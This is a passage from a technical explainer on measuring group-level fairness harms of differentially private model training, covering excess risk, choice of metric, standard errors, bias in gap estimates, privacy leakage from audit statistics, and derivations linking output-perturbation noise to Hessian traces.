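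Both studies compare the size of a gap before and after privacy is added, which is slightly different from comparing how much accuracy each group lost. In an example from Tran and Fioretto, accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for one group and from 80% to 70% for another. The gap closes, although the first group lost twice as much. A study that counts only widened gaps would miss this, as well as a case where the groups swap places and the gap stays the same size.

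### Tuning uses up privacy

Using private data to choose hyperparameters can leak information about that data, even if the final training run has a valid privacy guarantee. The stated ε may cover only that final run.

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues calculated a total ε of 27 for tuning and training a private model. Each private run had ε = 5, and five-fold cross-validation trains on every record four times, which adds up to 20 under the simplest accounting rule. The search over settings added 2, and the final model added 5. The factor e^ε in the guarantee is about 148 at ε = 5 and over 500 billion at ε = 27. The total is a conservative upper limit, but it is practically worthless as a formal guarantee. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the private model with reused settings at ε = 27, and it still did worse on most measures.

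Reusing non-private settings doesn't avoid the problem because, as Demelius and colleagues point out, those settings also come from the sensitive data and no privacy accounting covers them. Their own figure of ε = 5 doesn't include the privacy loss from the search for settings. Methods for private tuning exist, such as randomised searches with a known privacy loss, but they are immature and hard to combine with cross-validation. Tests they cite offer some reassurance, having found hardly any leakage from tuning in practical scenarios, where the attacker doesn't control the validation process.

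A reader comparing two studies at "ε = 5" should therefore check whether both values of ε include the search. If only one does, the two private models don't have the same protection, so their accuracy and gaps aren't directly comparable.

### Loss, accuracy or AUC

Measuring harm by loss instead of accuracy can change which group private training appears to harm more. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and private training lowers the probability it gives to a correct label from 0.99 to 0.60. The cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the prediction stays correct. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 instead, the cross-entropy rises by only 0.04, but the prediction becomes wrong.

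Suppose the first change happens to everyone in group a and the second to everyone in group b. The excess risk is then 0.50 for group a and 0.04 for group b, so private training harms group a about 12 times as much when harm is measured by loss. But group a's accuracy doesn't change, while group b's falls from 100% to zero.

Real results are usually less extreme, but the measure can still affect the conclusion. Esipova and colleagues tested three variants of DP-SGD meant to reduce the gap between "2" and "8". DPSGD-F, which adapts the clipping bound to each group, left the smallest gap in loss (0.56, against 0.60 and 0.71 for the other two) but the largest gap in accuracy (16.4 points, against 12.8 and 14.8). Some of these differences are within the experiment's margin of error, but someone choosing a method from the averages would pick a different one depending on whether they compared loss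 or accuracy.

Whether loss or accuracy is the better measure depends on how people will use the model. If a bank rejects everyone above a fixed probability of default, applicants care whether the decision is right, so accuracy at that cutoff is the better measure. If the bank uses the probability to set interest rates, a fall in confidence can cost applicants money even when no decision changes, and loss captures that. The main weakness of loss is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate a small group's average. If the model gives one person's correct label a probability of 0.0001, that person adds 0.09 to the average loss of a group of 100.

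AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. AUC can be computed without choosing a cutoff and, unlike accuracy, it doesn't favor a model that always predicts the more common label.

In the Adult data, about 12% of the women and 31% of the men earn more than $50,000. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would be right for about 88% of the women and 69% of the men. Its accuracy gap would be 19 points, compared with 11 points for the trained non-private model. Training with differential privacy can therefore widen an accuracy gap simply by pushing the model towards the common label.

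AUC can miss this failure. One of the private models that Demelius and colleagues trained on these data, with a badly chosen clipping bound, predicted a low income for everyone. Its overall AUC was still 0.81, because it ranked people fairly well even though every score fell below the cutoff. The AUC gap between men and women was 0.02, smaller than the non-private model's 0.05. Someone looking only at AUC would conclude that privacy had reduced the disparity, even though the model's decisions were useless.

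An AUC computed within one group compares the group's members only with one another, so it stays the same if private training lowers all of their scores equally, even if none of them then reaches the cutoff for a loan. AUC also isn't an average over records, so the population's AUC drop isn't the weighted average of the groups' drops, and the formulas that link ξ_a to the pairwise gap don't apply.

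For most purposes, a study should report both the excess risk in loss and the drop in accuracy for each group, and add AUC if people will use the model to rank cases. If the measures disagree, private training may have changed the model's confidence but not its decisions, or the reverse.

### Absolute or relative drops

Excess risk is an absolute difference, but some studies divide the drop in performance by the baseline. This can change which group appears to be harmed more. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% for group a and from 70% to 61% for group b. Group a lost more in absolute terms (10 points against 9), but group b lost more relative to its baseline accuracy (12.9% against 10.5%). Relative to the baseline error rate, group a is far worse off, because its errors tripled from 5% to 15% while group b's rose by less than a third, from 30% to 39%. The absolute difference is the same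 size whether one measures accuracy or error.

Relative changes in loss are even less stable, because a good baseline has a loss close to zero. In the digit experiment by Esipova and colleagues, private training raised the loss on "2" from 0.06 to 0.67 and on "8" from 0.32 to 2.56. The relative increase was larger for "2" (11-fold, against 8-fold for "8"), yet the private model still recognised 89% of the twos and only 26% of the eights.

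Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, use relative drops to study private image generators. They define fairness as equal degradation from the non-private baseline, which is the same idea as an excess risk gap of zero. They pre-trained a generator on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then fine-tuned it separately on two sets of real photos, CelebA and FairFace, without privacy, at ε = 10 and at ε = 1. Each generator produced a synthetic dataset with the same labels as the original. Archbold and colleagues then trained classifiers on the synthetic faces and tested them on real ones the generator hadn't seen. For each attribute or demographic group, they computed

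relative AUC drop = (AUC without privacy − AUC with privacy) / AUC without privacy × 100%

To test whether rarer groups lost more, the study correlated each group's drop in performance with its share of the data. A negative correlation means that rarer groups had larger drops. The p-values in the table are adjusted for multiple tests.

| Dataset | ε | Overall AUC (without privacy → with it) | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | p-value |
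|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 10 | 0.872 → 0.595 | −0.73 | −0.67 | 0.006 |
| FairFace | 1 | 0.872 → 0.514 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.891 → 0.789 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.56 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.891 → 0.548 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.72 |

The drops are clearly linked to rarity only on FairFace at ε = 10. Even there, people aged 20–29 and Latino-Hispanic people had drops of over 20%, although each group made up more than 15% of the data. On CelebA, smiling, neckties and eyeglasses had large drops despite being fairly common. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise may more easily destroy features confined to a small part of the image, but they didn't test this.

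The lack of correlation at ε = 1 is weak evidence that rarity stopped mattering. Overall AUC on FairFace was 0.514, barely better than chance, so performance for most groups had little room to fall further. The formula obscures this because it divides by the whole AUC, including the 0.5 that random scores would give. It puts the overall drop at ε = 1 at 41%, which suggests that the model kept more than half of its ability. Measured against the part of the AUC above chance, the drop is 96% (0.358 out of 0.372).

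Near the 0.5 floor, the relative drop mostly reflects how good the baseline was. If privacy pushes every group to 0.5, a group that started at 0.95 drops by 47% and one that started at 0.75 drops by 33%, although both now get random scores. A study that reports relative drops should also give each group's baseline and private values so that readers can calculate the absolute drops.

### Training data or held-out data

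In the original definition, L(θ; D_a) is the loss on the group's training records. Many experiments use held-out records instead. The two versions can differ a lot because a model trained without differential privacy may memorise individual training records, and differential privacy limits this memorisation.

Suppose a non-private model has a loss of 0.02 on a group's training records and 0.40 on new records from the same group, while the private model has losses of 0.45 and 0.46. The group's excess risk is then 0.43 on the training data and 0.06 on the new data. Most of the 0.43 reflects lost memorisation, which would not have improved predictions on new records. Measuring excess risk on training data can also distort comparisons between groups, because a network may have to memorise more of a small or varied group's records to fit them.

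Training data are the right choice for checking the theory, because the gradients and Hessians in the formulas come from those records. Held-out data are better for judging the effect on people who will use the system later. On held-out data, R_a may be negative for every group at once if clipping and noise reduce overfitting. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues hypothesise that this regularising effect may explain some of their results.

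Neither training nor tuning should use the test records. Demelius and colleagues chose settings on validation data and reported results on a separate test set, which avoids picking settings that happen to suit the test records. The private and baseline models also need to be tested on the same records, or the excess risk will mix the effect of privacy with differences between samples.

### Protected attributes or class labels

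The definition works for any division of the records into groups. Esipova and colleagues allow the group to be a feature in the data, a separate attribute, or the label that the model is trained to predict. Their digit experiment uses the labels "2" and "8" as the groups.

Class labels are convenient because every labelled dataset has them, and a researcher can make one class as rare as the experiment needs. But results for classes don't carry over directly to groups of people. Accuracy on the class "8" is the share of eights that the model labels correctly, so it falls if private training makes the model less likely to predict "8" for any given image. A group such as women usually contains people with both labels, so a similar shift away from one label may cause errors for some members and correct them for others.

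Santana de Oliveira and colleagues criticise earlier work for confusing the two and for creating minorities artificially by deleting examples. The criticism is fair with regard to the size of the harm. Demelius and colleagues found that reused settings widened the accuracy gap by 25 points for the digits and by at most 7 points for any other dataset. The digit experiments are still useful as a controlled way to study how clipping and noise affect rare examples.

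Archbold and colleagues report a figure for each race and age group, but it measures how well a classifier recognises that someone belongs to the group. A large drop for people in their twenties means that the classifier became worse at identifying their age, not that other predictions about them, such as their gender, became less accurate. The eyeglasses comparison groups people by an attribute separate from the label, but the two are correlated. In the version of the photos that Demelius and colleagues used, 80% of the people with glasses were men, compared with 39% of the people without. A private model that uses glasses as a sign of being male would make most of its extra mistakes on women who wear them, and the average for everyone with glasses would hide how much accuracy those women lost.

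## Estimating the gap from repeated training runs

The expected loss in the definition of excess risk averages over every model that private training could produce from a dataset. Nobody can train them all, so researchers train a sample of models and average the results. Tran and colleagues used 100 repetitions for each estimate, while Esipova and colleagues used five. A sound estimate takes eight steps:

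1. Fix the groups, the loss, the split into training and test data, and the privacy parameters ε and δ.
2. Train K₀ non-private baselines that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data.
3. Train K private models on the same training data, again with different seeds.
4. For each run, compute each group's mean loss on the same test records.
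5. For each group, average the loss over the private runs and subtract the average over the baselines. The result estimates R_a.
6. Subtract one group's estimate from the other's, and take the absolute value last.
7. Attach a standard error to each excess risk and each difference.
8. Report every group's loss and accuracy under both models, as well as the gaps.

Step 1 should also define a single record. *How to DP-fy ML* points out that a guarantee for one example protects a person who contributed many examples less, so two studies with the same ε may protect people to different degrees. Step 8 matters because a gap of 0.02 could come from excess risks of 0.01 and 0.03, or of 2.01 and 2.03.

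### Randomness in training

The gap between groups can vary widely across training runs that differ only in their seed, even when overall performance barely changes. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found this for the gap in error rates between women and men across 50 networks trained without differential privacy to predict income from census data.

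Nearly all of this variation came from the order of the training data. It stayed large when the networks started from the same parameters, but mostly disappeared when they saw the data in the same order. The latest parameter updates strongly affected the gap, and predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. The researchers could raise or lower a group's accuracy by choosing the data order for a single epoch, with little effect on overall performance. A study should therefore choose its seeds in advance and report all of them, since one favourable seed could make a method look fair.

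The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it is estimating. For the randomness in training, it is

SE_train = √(s²/K + s₀²/K₀)

where s is the standard deviation of the group's mean loss across the private runs, and s₀ is the same quantity across the baselines. For the difference between two groups, s and s₀ should be the standard deviations of the within-run difference. Both groups' losses come from the same model and often rise or fall together, so treating them as independent would give the wrong error.

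A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With only five runs, s is uncertain, so the interval for a simple average should extend about 2.8 standard errors on each side.

For large models, Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring how much the gap varies between epochs of a single run, which takes less compute than training repeatedly. In their experiments, this was a good proxy for the variation between runs. The DP-SGD guarantee already covers intermediate versions of the model, so examining them doesn't weaken the privacy of the training records. But their experiments used ordinary training, so anyone using the proxy for DP-SGD should first compare it with a few full runs.

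### Small test groups

The other source of uncertainty is the choice of test records. A group's test records are a sample of the people the model might serve, and a different sample would give a different loss. For each test record i, let dᵢ be its average loss over the private runs minus its average loss over the baselines. If the group has m test records, then

SE_test = sd(dᵢ)/√m

where sd is the standard deviation over the group's records. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions. It works because models tend to find the same records hard, and the subtraction removes much of that shared variation. If the two models' losses vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

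For a pairwise gap, SE_test is √(SE_test,a² + SE_test,b²), because the two groups contain different records. The total standard error is approximately √(SE_train² + SE_test²). This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both terms include the variation specific to each combination of run and record.

More training runs reduce only the first term. Suppose dᵢ has a standard deviation of 1.0, the group's mean loss has a standard deviation of 0.10 across private runs, and the baseline doesn't vary. The total standard error of the group's excess risk is then:

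| Test records in the group | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| 200 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.032 |

For a group with 50 test records, increasing the number of runs from 5 to 100 hardly makes the estimate more precise. Even with unlimited runs, the 95% interval would extend 0.28 on each side of the estimate, so an estimated excess risk of 0.25 would be compatible with no harm. Five runs with 1,000 test records would give a much more precise estimate.

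Results can be stable across runs and still be unreliable. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues reported the same accuracy for Native Hawaiian women in all ten runs of the tuned private model, so the standard error across runs is zero. But if the test set held 22 of these women, as the figure suggests, the choice of which women were included would alone give a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

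The only real fix is to test on more records from the small group. Moving some of them from the training data to the test set would improve the estimate but might make the model worse. Cross-validation can test every record on a model that didn't train on it, but it multiplies the number of training runs.

Several records from the same person or household also provide less information than the same number of independent records. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error on a reading test. If a dataset contains many photos of each person, the calculation should treat people, not photos, as the independent units.

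SE_test is unnecessary if the question is only about the records being evaluated. The original definition measures loss on a fixed training dataset, so only the randomness in training matters. Changing the seed on a fixed training set doesn't measure how the result would vary with different training data. Measuring that requires repeating the whole procedure on new splits or samples.

### Absolute gaps near zero

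Estimates of the absolute gap are biased upwards when the true gap is close to zero, because errors in either direction make the estimate positive and so don't cancel. If the true difference is zero and the estimated difference has normally distributed errors, the expected absolute gap is about 0.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.15, a study would report a gap of 0.12 on average even if private training had harmed both groups equally.

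Taking absolute values before averaging makes the bias worse. Suppose the difference between two groups' excess risks is 0.10, −0.10, 0.05, −0.05 and 0 in five runs. The average difference is zero, but the average absolute difference is 0.06, and adding more runs like these would not bring it to zero.

The problem grows with the number of groups, particularly if some are small. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six common summaries of differences between groups. One was the largest deviation from the average, which resembles the largest ξ_a. All six exaggerated the true disparity in simulations. A study that compares 40 small groups can therefore report a larger disparity than one that compares five large groups, even if the true disparity is the same in both.

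Lum and colleagues propose measuring disparity by the variance between groups and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. For G groups with estimates Y_g and standard errors σ_g, the corrected variance is

(1/(G − 1)) · Σ(Y_g − Ȳ)² − (1/G) · Σσ_g²

where Ȳ is the average of the estimates. The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent. This is reasonable for test sampling, but training randomness affects all groups through the same model. A study of excess risk would therefore need enough runs to make SE_train small before using it.

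The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test records with replacement and recomputes the measure, doesn't automatically solve the problem. In simulations with 100 small groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value 10–15% of the time when the groups differed, and never when they were equal. Resampling had added noise to estimates that were already noisy. Correcting for both sources of noise raised coverage to 93–99.7%.

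The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on the Adult dataset and compared its true positive rates across racial and age groups. The smallest group had about 0.1% of the test records. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity, but the corrected ones included zero.

With only two groups, it is simpler to report R_a − R_b with its sign and a confidence interval. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) takes a similar approach to performance disparities in general, checking whether the interval includes zero. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove equal harm. If it runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the study was too small to tell whether the groups were harmed equally.

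### The skewed digits and the eyeglasses photos

In their digit experiment, for example, Esipova and colleagues kept each training image of an "8" with a probability of 9%, which left about 500 eights and about 6,000 of each other digit. The test set stayed balanced, with about 1,000 images per digit. They trained a small convolutional network with 80,522 parameters for 60 epochs, in batches of 256. For DP-SGD, they used a clipping bound of 1 and σ = 0.8, which gave ε = 5.90 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

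The photo experiment used a similar network to predict gender in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photos. Eyeglasses appeared in 12% of the photos of men and 2% of the photos of women. About 80% of the photos were for training and 10% for testing. Training lasted 30 epochs with the same clipping bound and noise, which gave ε = 2.49 at the same δ.

The table adds standard errors across the five seeds to the results given earlier for the non-private model and ordinary DP-SGD.

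| Group | Loss, non-private | Loss, DP-SGD | Excess risk | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit "2" | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 8.9 ± 0.1 |
| Digit "8" | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 2.56 ± 0.04 | 2.24 ± 0.03 | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| Without eyeglasses | 0.11 ± 0.00 | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 9.3 ± 0.3 |
| With eyeglasses | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 1.34 ± 0.05 | 1.10 ± 0.05 | 15.7 ± 0.6 |

The pairwise gap in loss is 1.63 ± 0.03 for the digits and 0.61 ± 0.05 for the photos. The gap in accuracy is 48.9 ± 1.3 points for the digits and 6.4 ± 0.7 points for the photos.

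The photo results also allow an estimate of the gap between each group's excess risk and the population's. About 6.5% of all the photos show eyeglasses. If the test set has the same share, the population excess risk is 0.935 × 0.49 + 0.065 × 1.10 = 0.53, so the gap is 0.57 for photos with eyeglasses and 0.04 for those without. The same calculation for the digits would require the results for the other eight digits.

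These standard errors measure variation across seeds but not variation from the choice of test images. For accuracy, a rough upper estimate of the missing error takes √(p(1 − p)/m) as each model's standard error, where p is its accuracy and m is the number of test images, and combines the two by adding their variances. It is an upper estimate because it ignores the benefit of pairing. The result is about 1.1 points for "2", roughly ten times the reported error of 0.1, and about 1.8 points for "8".

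Including both sources raises the standard error of the digits' accuracy gap from 1.3 to about 2.5 points, which hardly matters for a gap of 48.9. The increase matters more for the photos, where the test set should contain about 1,300 with eyeglasses. The standard error of that gap rises from 0.7 to about 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 10 points. Private training still clearly reduced accuracy more for the eyeglasses group, but the size of the difference is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.7.

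### Confident errors

The private models' losses are surprisingly high for their accuracy. A model that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would have a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The private model recognised 26% of the eights, but its loss on them was higher, at 2.56. On photos with eyeglasses, the private model was right 74% of the time, but its loss was 1.34, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave each gender a probability of 50%.

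Confident mistakes explain these results. In the photo task, a correct prediction gives the right label a probability of at least 50%, so it adds between 0 and 0.69 to the total loss. The 26% of predictions that were wrong account for the rest, with an average loss between 3.2 and 5.2. In those cases, the model typically gave the correct label a probability between 0.6% and 4%.

DP-SGD often produces this kind of overconfidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found it in both image and text models, and their controlled experiments suggested that clipping individual gradients is a major cause. In a task on photos of food, accuracy was 76% for the private model and 82% for the non-private one. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 15 percentage points for the private model and 3.5 for the non-private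 one.

Temperature scaling, which divides all of the model's scores by one number before converting them to probabilities, reduced that difference to about 5 points. It changes the model's confidence but not its choice of label, so part of a group's excess risk in cross-entropy may disappear without any prediction changing. Accuracy fell slightly because choosing the number required setting aside some training data.

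Confident errors also make small groups harder to measure. A sample that happens to contain none of these errors will have a low mean and a misleadingly small standard error. A study should check how much of each group's loss comes from its worst 1% or 5% of records. Reporting the median of dᵢ would also help, though it can't replace the mean, because serious errors on a few people still matter.

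### Privacy leaks from the measure itself

Measuring excess risk requires a baseline model trained on the same sensitive records as the private model, but without clipping or noise. Publishing that baseline would undo the protection of private training. The (ε, δ) guarantee covers the private model and anything computed from it alone, but not a statistic that also depends on the baseline or on other people's test records.

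Publishing a group's exact loss discloses far less than publishing the whole model, but it can still expose someone. Suppose an organisation reports a mean loss of 0.50 for a group of 10 people, then 0.70 for the same model after one more person joins the group. The newcomer's loss must be 11 × 0.70 − 10 × 0.50 = 2.7, so the model gave their correct label a probability of about 7%. Anyone who knows the person's features and can query the model may be able to work out the label.

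Fairness statistics can also reveal which group a person belongs to. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) consider developers who can't see protected attributes but may ask a compliance team for the gap between groups. If the developers submit two models whose predictions differ for only one person, the difference between the two gaps reveals that person's group. When one group is much smaller than the rest, the developers can identify everyone's group with far fewer queries than there are people.

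Repeated runs add to the privacy loss. According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), the total privacy loss of k private runs grows at most in proportion to k, and more advanced accounting reduces this to roughly √k. Under the linear bound, publishing all five private digit models would raise ε from 5.90 to 29.5. Even if the five models stay internal, any exact average computed from them still depends on all five.

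An auditor can keep the baselines and individual results inside a secure system and publish only a few summary figures. Rounding these figures makes attacks harder, but the auditor has to add noise to get a formal privacy guarantee.

Noise works well for counts because replacing one test record changes the number of correct predictions in a group by at most one. At ε = 1, the usual noise for such a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, which is 2.8 percentage points of accuracy in a group of 50 but 0.14 points in a group of 1,000. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, note that confusion matrices, which count the combinations of predicted and actual labels, suit this approach for the same reason. By contrast, in their simulated audits, anonymising individual records could make the results unreliable.

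Cross-entropy is harder to protect because a single loss has no upper limit. An auditor would first have to cap each loss, and should use the same cap for both models. With a cap of 5 and a group of 50, one record can change the mean by 0.1. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, as large as the sampling error for a group of 50 in the earlier table.

This kind of noise protects the people in the test data, but not those whose records trained the baseline. One training record could, in principle, change a neural network's predictions for many test records, and no useful bound on the effect is known. But if the loss is convex and regularised, and no record's gradient has a norm above 1, replacing one of n training records moves the baseline's parameters by at most 2/(nλ), where λ is the strength of the regulariser. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, a group's mean loss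 can change by at most 0.02, so a modest amount of noise is enough to protect the training records.

Some methods measure the gap without showing a central auditor the raw values. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (2022) describes a system in which each person's device randomly alters their group label and performance value before sending them. The recipient can still estimate the gap between groups, but can't be sure which group anyone belongs to. An organisation could also measure the gap on similar public data, although the results may not carry over to its own users, and public datasets sometimes contain private information.

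### What to demand of a reported gap

A reader should expect a study to report:

- each group's loss and accuracy under both the private and non-private models;
- the signed difference in excess risk, and whether the study took absolute values before or after averaging;
- the number of test records in each group, and the number of people if some contributed several records;
- the number of private and baseline runs, with the results of every seed included;
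- a confidence interval that covers both training randomness and the choice of test records;
- how much of each group's mean loss comes from a few very large errors;
- ε, δ, what counts as one record, and whether the guarantee covers the published statistics as well as the private model.

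## How added noise produces a gap

Output perturbation isolates the effect of noise because it involves no clipping and adds noise only once, to the trained parameters. Tran and colleagues show that with this method, a group's excess risk depends mainly on how sharply its loss curves around the non-private baseline θ*, so the same noise harms a group with a sharply curved loss more than one with a nearly flat loss.

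### Expanding the group loss

Under output perturbation, the change in the parameters, Δ, is simply the added noise. Each entry of Δ is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance v. For a convex, twice-differentiable loss, this simplifies both terms of the earlier expansion, R_a ≈ g_a · E[Δ] + ½·E[ΔᵀH_aΔ]:

- The first-order term, g_a · E[Δ], is zero because the noise has mean zero.
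- The second-order term is a sum over pairs of parameters. The noise on two different parameters is independent, so those products average to zero. The noise on a single parameter has an average square of v, which leaves v times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. That sum is the Hessian trace, Tr(H_a).

The result is

R_a ≈ ½ · v · Tr(H_a)

The gap between group a and the population is therefore ξ_a ≈ ½ · v · |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|, where H is the Hessian of the average loss over the whole population. The gap between groups a and b has the same form, with Tr(H_b) in place of Tr(H).

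The first-order term disappears, even though g_a is usually not zero for a single group, because any noise vector is as likely as its opposite and the first-order gains and losses cancel. The effect of curvature remains because a convex loss rises more in one direction than it falls in the opposite one. Jensen's inequality guarantees that R_a is at least zero for every convex loss and every amount of zero-mean noise. Output perturbation therefore can't benefit any group on average, although other private training methods sometimes can.

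In a single released model, the first-order term doesn't cancel, and its standard deviation is √v · ‖g_a‖. If one group has 90% of the records and the other has 10%, the smaller group's gradient at θ* is nine times as long (ignoring the regulariser), so its loss varies about nine times as much from one release to another. If v is 0.01 and the smaller group has a gradient norm of 0.3 and a Hessian trace of 0.96, its excess risk is about 0.005, but the standard deviation of its first-order term is 0.03.

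### Averages and sums

The formula should use the Hessian of the group's average loss. The paper's theorem defines H_a with a sum over the group's records, but the proof expands L(θ; D_a), which is an average.

Suppose two groups have 900 and 100 records, and every record has a Hessian trace of 1. Averaging over each group's records gives both groups a trace of 1 and the same excess risk. Summing gives traces of 900 and 100, so the formula would wrongly predict nine times as much harm to the larger group. Averaging is also consistent with the rule that the population excess risk is the weighted average of the groups' excess risks, because Tr(H) = Σ p_a · Tr(H_a).

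### The amount of noise

If no record's gradient has a norm above 1, output perturbation needs noise with variance v = (2σ/(nλ))², where λ is the strength of the regulariser and σ depends on ε and δ. Substituting this into the formula gives

R_a ≈ 2σ² · Tr(H_a) / (n²λ²)

Since σ is roughly inversely proportional to ε, halving ε makes every group's excess risk and the gaps about four times as large. Tran and colleagues describe the gap as proportional to σ, but their formula contains σ². Doubling the number of records divides the excess risks by four if the traces stay the same.

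Group size doesn't appear, but it can still matter indirectly. A small group has little influence on θ*, so the model's predictions for its members may have low confidence.

### Large inputs

The simplest example is a linear model θᵀx with squared loss, (θᵀx − y)². The Hessian for one record is 2xxᵀ, and its trace is 2‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the input norm, or the length of the feature vector. The loss is exactly quadratic, so the expansion has no error:

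R_a = v · E_a[‖x‖²]

where E_a is the average over group a's records. Neither the labels nor the quality of the model's predictions affects the result. Tran and colleagues conclude that output perturbation doesn't guarantee equal excess risk even for this simple model, since nothing forces the groups to have similar inputs.

In their second corollary, the gap is zero if the groups have equal average norms, but the correct condition is equal average *squared* norms. The paper squares the norm in the trace in its main text but not in its appendix, and it omits the factor of 2 in both. Suppose everyone in group a has an input norm of 2, while half of group b has a norm of 1 and half has a norm of 3. The average norm is 2 in both groups, but the average squared norms are 4 and 5. With v = 0.5, the excess risks are 2.0 and 2.5.

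Ordinary preprocessing can give a minority larger inputs. Tran and colleagues standardised every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the whole dataset. Suppose a feature has a mean of −0.2 for a majority with 90% of the records and 1.8 for the remaining 10%, with a variance of 0.64 within each group. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 overall, but its average squared value is 0.68 for the majority and 3.88 for the minority, because the overall mean is closer to the majority's mean.

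Standardising each group separately gives both groups the same average squared norm, and this narrowed the gap in the paper's experiments. But the system then has to know a person's group whenever it makes a prediction.

### Uncertain predictions

For binary logistic regression, the model's confidence matters as well. Let f be the probability that the model gives to the positive label. The Hessian trace for one record is

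f(1 − f)‖x‖²

The factor f(1 − f) has its maximum, 0.25, at f = 0.5, which is the decision boundary. It falls to 0.0475 at f = 0.95 and to about 0.01 at f = 0.99. Noise has the most effect near the boundary because the predicted probability changes fastest there.

Suppose every record has ‖x‖² = 4 and the noise variance is 0.5. The model's confidence in its predictions is 0.95 for group a and 0.60 for group b.

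- For group a, the trace is 0.95 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.19, so R_a ≈ ½ × 0.5 × 0.19 ≈ 0.05.
- For group b, the trace is 0.60 × 0.40 × 4 = 0.96, so R_b ≈ ½ × 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.24.

The inputs and the noise are the same for both groups, yet group b's excess risk is about five times as large.

The true label doesn't appear in the trace, so a confident mistake adds as little to it as a confident correct prediction. If the baseline is confidently wrong about many members of a group, the group has a high loss without privacy but may have a low excess risk. Noise therefore increases the disadvantage of a high-loss group only if the baseline is also uncertain about its members.

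With K classes and a softmax model, which assigns a probability f_k to each class, the trace becomes (1 − Σf_k²)‖x‖². The first factor is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/K, when all classes are equally likely. With more than two classes, this factor is better described as uncertainty than as closeness to the decision boundary, the term Tran and colleagues use. In a ten-class problem, the factor is 0.5 for a record exactly on the boundary between two classes, with a probability of 0.5 for each, and 0.9 for a record with a probability of 0.1 for every class.

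Input norms matter less for accuracy than for loss. In a linear classifier, the noise changes a record's score θᵀx by a random amount with standard deviation √v · ‖x‖. Making x ten times as long multiplies both the score and the noise by ten, so the prediction is no more likely to flip. Whether the noise flips a prediction depends on the angular margin, which is the signed margin divided by the input norm. *On the Impact of Output Perturbation on Fairness in Binary Linear Classification* shows that the distribution of angular margins determines how output perturbation affects group fairness.

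In the logistic example, the chance that a prediction flips is 1.9% for group a and 39% for group b. Accuracy falls by less than this because some flips correct a mistake. If the baseline is right as often as its confidence implies, accuracy falls by about 1.7 percentage points for group a and 7.7 for group b.

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves upper bounds on how much private training can change several common measures of group fairness. The bounds are tighter for models with large margins.

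### Evidence from logistic regression

Tran and colleagues tested the formula on logistic regression with λ = 1. They varied ε from 0.005 to 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and averaged 100 runs for each result. Groups with a larger Hessian trace tended to have a larger excess risk, and the relationship weakened as ε rose and the noise shrank, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but each dataset had only two groups, so the experiment mainly tests whether the formula ranks them correctly. The paper labels the plotted quantity as the excess risk gap but describes it in the text as excess risk. Only the excess risks can confirm the ranking, because the gap ξ is always larger for the smaller of two groups.

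The values of ε are also far below the usual range of 1 to 10. With 10,000 records, λ = 1 and gradients of norm at most 1, the standard noise formula gives v ≈ 0.04 at ε = 0.005 but only about 0.000004 at ε = 0.5. At ordinary values of ε, output perturbation would do almost no measurable harm to such a model. This depends on strong regularisation, which can itself make the model less accurate. Excess risk doesn't include that loss of accuracy, because the baseline has the same regulariser.

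### Where the approximation fails

The formula approximates the loss as quadratic, which is reasonable only close to θ*. Farther away, the logistic loss flattens on one side and becomes nearly linear on the other. For the earlier example with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, the table compares the formula with the result of integrating the loss over the noise.

| Noise variance v | R_a, R_b by the formula | R_a, R_b by integration | Gap by the formula | Gap by integration |
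|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005, 0.024 | 0.005, 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.05, 0.24 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.48, 2.40 | 0.75, 1.22 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
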